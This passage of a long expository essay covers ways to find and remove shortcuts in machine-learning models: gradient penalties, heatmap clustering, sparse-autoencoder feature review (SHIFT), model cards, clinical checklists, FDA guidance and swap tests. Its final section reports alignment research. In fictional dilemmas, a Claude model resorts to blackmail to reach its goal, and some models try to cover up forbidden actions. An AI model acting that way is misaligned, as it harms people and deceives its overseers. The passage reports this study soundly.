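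Here the researchers had added the squares themselves, so they knew where every one was. Marking real pictures takes longer, though people may not have to mark all of them. In a simpler experiment with tiny coloured images, the network switched from one rule to another when about 5% of the examples were marked. Fifty marked examples were enough if every round of training included some of them.

Choosing λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best score on held-back data can fail. If those data contain the same shortcut as the training data, a network that uses the shortcut will score best. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large, but this rule of thumb is not guaranteed to work.

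Marking parts of an image does not help against a shortcut that is spread across the image. The networks that recognised hospitals could do so from most parts of an X-ray, and marking all of those parts would leave little to diagnose from. A near-zero gradient can also wrongly suggest that a network ignores a pixel. When the network's confidence in an answer is very high, a small change to any pixel makes almost no difference, even if that pixel is the reason the confidence is high.

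When people don't know what to mark, developers can train one network, find the inputs it is most sensitive to, and train a second network with a penalty for sensitivity to those inputs. They can repeat this several times and let an expert choose among the results. The expert might find it easier to compare networks that work differently than to look for a fault in one. On the digits, the second network ignored the grey squares well enough to reach normal accuracy, but some later networks began using them again.

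### Removing an artefact found in heatmaps

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended the method of grouping similar heatmaps to ImageNet. Their program ranks categories by how sharply their heatmaps separate into groups, and a person inspects the pictures in the most distinct groups. They found a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, Chinese characters printed across cartons, and mannequin heads above stoles.

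The person still has to decide which groups are a problem. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct groups contained good pictures of trunks, and only the third consisted of pictures of men's upper bodies. A category with a low rank could still have a problem. In a test with coloured digits, the program also missed some colours that the networks had learned to use.

Anders and colleagues offer two ways to remove an artefact's influence once someone has identified it. The first is to add the artefact to pictures from other categories and continue training the network, so that the artefact no longer indicates any one answer. On ImageNet this did not noticeably reduce accuracy on normal pictures. When the researchers added a jigsaw pattern to every test picture, the repaired network did far better than the unrepaired one. The garbage truck watermark made little difference to either network,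 so finding an artefact in the data doesn't prove that a network depends heavily on it.

The second method needs no retraining. The researchers compare the network's internal activity for pictures with and without the artefact and find a direction v, of length one, that separates them. They then replace the activity a for every picture with

a′ = a − (v·a − v·z) v

where z is the average activity for clean pictures. If a picture measures 5 along v and clean pictures average 1, the formula subtracts 4 along v and leaves everything else alone.

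The researchers tested the correction on a network that classifies skin lesions. In its training data, colourful plasters appeared only beside harmless moles, so the network could have classified a melanoma beside a plaster as harmless. When the researchers added the "plaster" direction to the network's activity for every picture, the average probability of the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.11. The correction brought it back to about 0.96.

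That recovery is weak evidence, because the correction cancels anything added along v, whatever v represents. Anders and colleagues recognised this and also compared heatmaps for real photographs. Correcting a deep layer of the network reduced the influence of the plasters and increased that of the moles, but correcting an earlier layer sometimes reduced the influence of the moles too.

A direction can also combine things that tend to occur together. Anders and colleagues tried to stop a network from using shirt collars as evidence that a face was male. Their correction also suppressed uncovered ears, and in some pictures of women the collar's influence increased. The person had approved removing "collars", but the correction removed whatever distinguished the chosen examples.

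### Sorting a network's own features

Listing the features a network uses and having somebody go through the list would be closer to the old practice. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) did this with crowd workers, who judged the five most important learned features for each of 768 ImageNet categories, or 3,840 pairs of category and feature. The workers looked at pictures illustrating a feature and said whether it was part of the object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 468 pairs, or 12%, were spurious.

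The study had 137 workers, who completed about 140 tasks each at ten cents a task. They made roughly 19,200 judgements, or five per pair, for about $1,900. At the reported average of $8 an hour, each judgement took 45 seconds, so workers spent just under four minutes in total on each pair. Reviewing learned features is therefore affordable if people can see what each feature responds to. The question was easier than one about asthma, though, because a worker can see that snow is in the background without knowing anything about wolves.

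Language models have no pictures to show. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal activity as a sum of many features, only a few of them active at a time:

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + ε(x)

Here x is the activity at one point in the network, vᵢ is the direction for feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The last term, ε(x), is the part of x that the features don't capture. Training the autoencoder favors features that are rarely active, and people find these much easier to interpret than individual units of the network.

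The procedure, SHIFT, has four steps. A program estimates how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's error on its training examples, and lists the features with the largest effects. A person examines each listed feature and decides whether it is relevant to the task. The developers then fix the irrelevant features at zero. They can also retrain the classifier afterward to recover any accuracy it lost.

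Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using the activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier that sorted by gender would make no mistakes on that data. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so the same classifier would get only 50% of the professions right.

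The program listed 67 features. For each one, the researchers read the passages of general text that made it most active and checked which words became more or less likely without it. They rejected 55 features, including one that promoted language associated with women, and kept 12. At five minutes per feature, the review would take about five and a half hours.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Gender predicted | Worst group correct |
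|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The middle column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, where 50% means the answer does not predict gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups. In the second row, the classifier received only scores for how closely a biography matched a set of named concepts.

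After retraining, SHIFT did as well overall as a classifier trained from the start on data that included male nurses and female professors. In the fifth row, the researchers used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing those gave the same overall accuracy, but accuracy on the worst group was much lower than when people chose which features to remove.

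This is the section's best evidence that people can review what an end-to-end network has learned, but it has limits. Marks and colleagues set up the gender shortcut themselves, so they knew what to suspect, although the method doesn't require that knowledge. The task had two categories, and the language model was tiny. Their autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variation in the network's activity unexplained, and nobody can review a feature that falls in that unexplained part, ε(x).

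Most later work has tested the tools more than the human judgement. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) applied a version of SHIFT to a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, with a language model as the judge. Scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81, so the judge only modestly affected which autoencoders looked best. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the human judge with labelled data and also reduced the classifier's dependence on gender. But the human judge was meant to catch shortcuts that nobody had thought of, and anyone who has gender labels for a balanced set already knows about the gender shortcut.

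The review may at least be getting shorter. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that, on the same biographies, needs fewer features than SHIFT and much less computing time, especially for large models. Developers can also remove features during training. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It blocks chosen directions in a model's activity while developers adapt the model to a new task, so the adaptation can't use them.

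A network with enough freedom may find a way around such a block. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a model that learns arithmetic from text in pirate slang and picks up the slang as well. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* warns that simply removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model finds another way to represent the slang. The company says other algorithms can avoid this. SHIFT's retraining did not restore the classifier's reliance on gender, but *Scalable Circuit Learning* describes that step as retraining only the final linear classifier, which has little capacity to rebuild what people removed.

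### The dispute over interpretability

Some researchers doubt that inspecting features inside large models will ever be much use. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that no explanation of a model that takes up terabytes can be both accurate and short enough for a person to follow. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

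They also point to the field's record. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a unit seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different collection of text. A team at Google DeepMind spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, and the team's explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. Google DeepMind reduced its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

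The BERT result matters for SHIFT because Marks and colleagues judged their features by reading general text, not biographies. A feature that seems to be about hospitals in general text could respond to something else in a biography. The accuracy figures suggest that this did not happen often in their experiment, but it could still happen on other tasks.

The argument about length is weaker here. To decide whether the classifier uses gender, people only have to explain the 67 features that affect it most, not the whole language model. But they could still miss unusual cases, because a feature that matters for one biography in a thousand has a small average effect and would probably not make the list. The ranking of terms in the hospital readmission model could hide an error about a rare condition in much the same way.

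Goodfire replies to such doubts by proposing to judge the tools on a practical standard, whether they make training produce the results people want. It says developers can already shape broad traits, such as how wordy or cautious a model is, without a complete account of how the model works. That standard is reasonable, and SHIFT met it on the biographies. Doing worse than a baseline at detecting harmful messages is also a different failure from being unable to edit a classifier, since detection already has labelled examples to learn from.

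Both sides have a stake in the debate. Goodfire's business depends on interpretability, and Hendrycks works on a rival approach called representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many units and use them to change a model's behavior. In practice the two approaches overlap. Removing the plaster direction from the skin lesion network meant editing a pattern spread across many units, and nobody had to trace how the network used it.

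Goodfire also concedes that once developers have used a tool to change a model, a good result from the same tool is poor evidence that the change worked. This difficulty applies to every method here. The company suggests using one set of tools for training and another for checking, but notes that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent information, so they could miss the same problems. Marks and colleagues tested the classifier on male nurses and female professors, an independent check that showed SHIFT had worked.

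## Reviews, tests and written rules that make developers deliberate

Marks and colleagues knew to test their classifier on male nurses and female professors because they had set up the gender shortcut themselves. Most developers don't know in advance which shortcuts to test for. If formal practices have replaced the informal review, they must lead people to ask what a model might wrongly rely on. Since 2011, American bank regulators have called for independent reviewers with enough influence to get a model changed. Outside banking, developers mostly have standard forms, checklists, questions from a device regulator, and tests for particular shortcuts.

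### Forms for data sets and models

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a form on which the people who assemble a data set explain why they collected it, where it came from and what it should not be used for. Gebru's team wanted the questions to make people reflect, so they advised against automating the answers. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar form for trained models, the model card, on which developers list the factors that could affect how well the model works, including the instruments that captured its inputs. A hospital team that filled in the card carefully would have to write down that its X-rays came from two makes of portable scanner, and might then wonder whether the network could distinguish between them.

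Developers often leave the relevant parts of model cards blank. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 it held 74,970 models, and 32,111 (43%) had a card. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. About 30% of the limitations sections covered the data, which is where most shortcuts come from. So roughly 5% of the cards, or one model in 45 on the site, had a limitations section that covered the data.

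These figures are approximate because software sorted the text by keywords and topics, and the site presumably includes many hobby projects. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39% of the cards had a section on limitations.

A completed section doesn't prove that anyone thought about it, either. Only 639 cards covered environmental impact, and model-building software had apparently generated about 85% of those sections. Liang and colleagues also had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models, spending about 40 minutes on each card. Downloads rose moderately. The new cards may have helped users, but the models didn't change.

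More recent model cards may be more complete. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that, of 100 Hugging Face cards, more than 90% covered evaluation metrics and about 60% mentioned uses the model was not meant for. Fewer than 20% gave details on interpretability, where a card would most naturally say what the model relies on. The paper's sample is much smaller and its criteria are different, so it can't show how much practice has changed since 2022.

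Using a standard form seems to make only some difference. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) compared model cards with ordinary documentation that did not mention them. The ordinary documentation explained the intended use about as well as the cards, and sometimes better, but rarely covered ethical considerations. Cards from companies and on the code-sharing site GitHub covered ethics better, but those on Hugging Face did not, so a standard form evidently isn't enough to make people answer an awkward question.

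A card can record a review, but developers can fill in the card without holding a review. The person who writes it need not know the field, and nobody has to decide whether the model may use a given input. Even an honest entry such as "all the sick patients came from one hospital" has no effect unless somebody retrains the model or refuses to use it.

### Checklists for clinical models

Medicine has more demanding checklists. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, lists what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model. One item covers how they chose the initial predictors, such as from earlier literature, previous models or "all available predictors". A team can therefore comply fully with that item by writing that it used every column in the database. Readers would at least learn that nobody had selected the predictors, which they often can't tell from existing papers.

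PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge whether a model's development was sound and whether its reported accuracy is likely to be misleading. According to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, the tool has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. Both sets cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* explains that the predictor questions concern how researchers defined and preprocessed the inputs, and whether those inputs will be available when doctors use the model.

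Asking whether an input would be available at the time of prediction would rule out "length of stay" in the pneumonia data. It probably wouldn't rule out the antibiotic orders in Epic's sepsis model. Those orders reflect a doctor's suspicion of infection, but they are already in the hospital's computer when the model calculates the score.

When the input is a chest X-ray, a reviewer can answer all the predictor questions and learn very little. Researchers can define the input as a chest X-ray, describe how they resized it, and confirm that the hospital will have one when the model runs, even if their network detects pneumothorax by the chest tube. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to ask whether everything visible in the image would already be there when a doctor needs the diagnosis, which requires thinking of the tube. The questions about data sources are more useful for images, because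 asking where the healthy patients came from may reveal that they were toddlers.

These checklists also come late. Reviewers usually apply PROBAST+AI to published papers, when they cannot change the model, though developers could go through the same questions earlier. Many papers also leave out the information needed to answer them. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older PROBAST because many of the studies it covered did not report details such as safeguards against leakage. The reviewers expected a full PROBAST+AI assessment to measure mostly missing information.

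### What the American device regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical device off the market, so companies have to take its questions seriously. Its main guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is still a draft, marked as nonbinding and "not for implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency had made a final version one of its top priorities for the coming fiscal year. Until the guidance is final, companies can use the draft as a sign of what FDA reviewers would like to see.

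The FDA mostly wants descriptions and test results. Orrick's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's summary, says that a device's labeling should explain the model's inputs and outputs, the data used to validate it and its known limitations. The draft guidance includes an example model card. An FDA reviewer who reads such a card can delay the product, which someone reading a model card on Hugging Face can't do. But a company can truthfully describe the input as "chest X-ray" and can list only the limitations it knows about.

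According to another law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the FDA's draft asks companies to use "validation" only as device regulations define it, to mean showing that a device does what its intended use requires. Machine learning developers also use the word for work they do while building a model, such as choosing between versions. The bank's grey-line model did well on held-back files, but it could never have passed validation in the FDA's sense, because its intended use was to score new applicants.

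The FDA also encourages companies to submit a plan for future changes to a model. Once the agency accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This would let a company quickly retrain a model to remove a shortcut, but retraining can also introduce a new one, and patients then depend on the tests the company wrote into the plan to catch it.

For generative AI, the agency is at an earlier stage. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper seeking views on how to assess risk, evaluate devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's proposed scheme, which rates a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the approach but wants it refined. Such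 ratings could help the FDA decide how closely to examine a device, but not which shortcuts to look for.

### Designing a test for a shortcut

The main ways developers can test for a shortcut are to try the model in a different setting, compare its results across groups of cases, and change the suspected feature to see whether the answer changes.

An external test requires the least foresight because it can expose a shortcut that nobody has thought of. However, accuracy may also drop because the patients are different, so a drop alone doesn't establish the cause.

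Comparing a model's results between groups of patients is a more specific test. Suppose a pneumothorax model finds 95% of the patients who already have a chest tube and 50% of those who don't. If 800 of 1,000 test patients with the condition have a tube, the model finds 760 + 100 = 860 of them. The developers can report that it detects 86% of cases, even though it misses half of the untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. To make this comparison, someone first has to record which images show a tube, and few people would do that unless they already suspected that the model relied on it. Liang and colleagues found that evaluations on model cards tend to give one figure for the whole test set.

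Changing a feature is the clearest way to test whether a model relies on it. Suppose a pneumonia model was trained on X-rays from hospitals A and B, and pneumonia was far more common at A. A radiographer knows that the two hospitals use different left-right markers and suspects that the model treats A's marker as a sign of disease. If so, putting A's marker on X-rays of healthy patients from B should raise their scores, and the model will flag some patients it had previously cleared.

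To check, the team collects 400 X-rays from B that show no pneumonia and that the model has cleared. They make two edited copies of each. In the first, they replace the marker with one from A. In the second, they replace it with one from another X-ray taken at B, which involves the same editing but gives no false clue about the hospital. If the second set also produces new alarms, the editing is affecting the scores, and the team has to improve the editing before trusting the results.

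Before running the model, the team decides that A's marker must change the decision for fewer than 2% of such patients. They pass the model only if the marker changes no more than three decisions in 400. If the true rate were exactly 2%, they would expect eight changes, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be about 4%. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would still pass about 86% of the time.

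The 2% is a judgement about how many false alarms the hospital can accept, so it can't be calculated from statistics alone. It should be set in advance, because a team with a deadline could easily find reasons to accept 11 changes after seeing them. The hospital also has to agree beforehand not to use a model that fails. With that agreement, the test meets all four conditions for a safety review. People who know the field decide that the marker is irrelevant, and a model that relies on it can't go into use.

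A pass clears only the marker. The same model might still be using the edges of the picture or traces of the scanner.

The same test takes much less work when the inputs are named variables. A programmer changes "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and checks whether the predicted risk of death goes down. The doctors in Pittsburgh would surely have said that asthma shouldn't make a patient look safer, but nobody seems to have asked them beforehand. Writing the test would have made them state this expectation, which approving a list of inputs did not require, and the first model they tried would have failed the test.

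### Where the suspicion comes from

The marker test began with a radiographer's suspicion. Without that suspicion, the team would have had no reason to edit any X-rays, and the model might have gone into use with an excellent score. A swap test can check a suspicion much better than a discussion could, but someone has to raise the suspicion first, so the test depends on the kind of deliberation it is supposed to replace.

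Such tests depend on someone suspecting a problem, but that person need not be the developer. After Winkler's group published its results on surgical ink, any developer of a melanoma detector could test for the same problem. The lessons of an informal review, by contrast, mostly stayed with the people who took part. Suspicions can also come from a failed external test, from grouping similar heatmaps or from using a language model to probe a clinical score.

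But a list of known shortcuts covers only failures that have already happened. It also helps only the people who consult it, and end-to-end training can proceed without anyone testing for a hospital marker.

### Written rules for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose language models face a harder version of this problem, because they can't list the tasks in advance, let alone the shortcuts for each. Some now write down how the model should behave. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behavior the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic had to deliberate over what to write, and outsiders can read the document and object to particular passages.

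Unlike a list of inputs, Anthropic's constitution mainly describes what the model should do, not which patterns in a text should lead it to do so. Its effect is also less certain. A lender that deletes a variable from a scorecard knows that the score can no longer use that variable directly, whereas Anthropic acknowledges that it can add a sentence to the constitution and Claude may still behave otherwise.

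Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed a written specification of how the models should behave, then gave them the usual training on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed.

How well such training generalizes depends a good deal on the material. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could, for example, blackmail someone to reach its goal. It misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the assistant's answers also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

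That improvement was partly misleading. Training on cases that resembled the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes the remaining problems harder to detect. The bank's held-back loan files were misleading in the same way.

A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, worked better despite being quite unlike the test. These conversations matched the best results from the test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of the tests.

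OpenAI had less success with a related method in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). Its researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on documents about systems that behave badly. The first copy did better on questions close to those documents. When the models had to carry out tasks, both copies scored about the same on average as a third copy trained on neither set. These results don't contradict those of Kutasov and colleagues, because OpenAI used general fictional scenarios instead of its own rules and left out its usual safety training.

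Both studies used fairly old models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, in Anthropic's more recent experience, alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team used to concentrate on fully explaining how networks work, but now puts more effort into finding out why a model did something unwanted, such as trying to cover up forbidden actions. Those investigations are closer to debugging than to a review of inputs.
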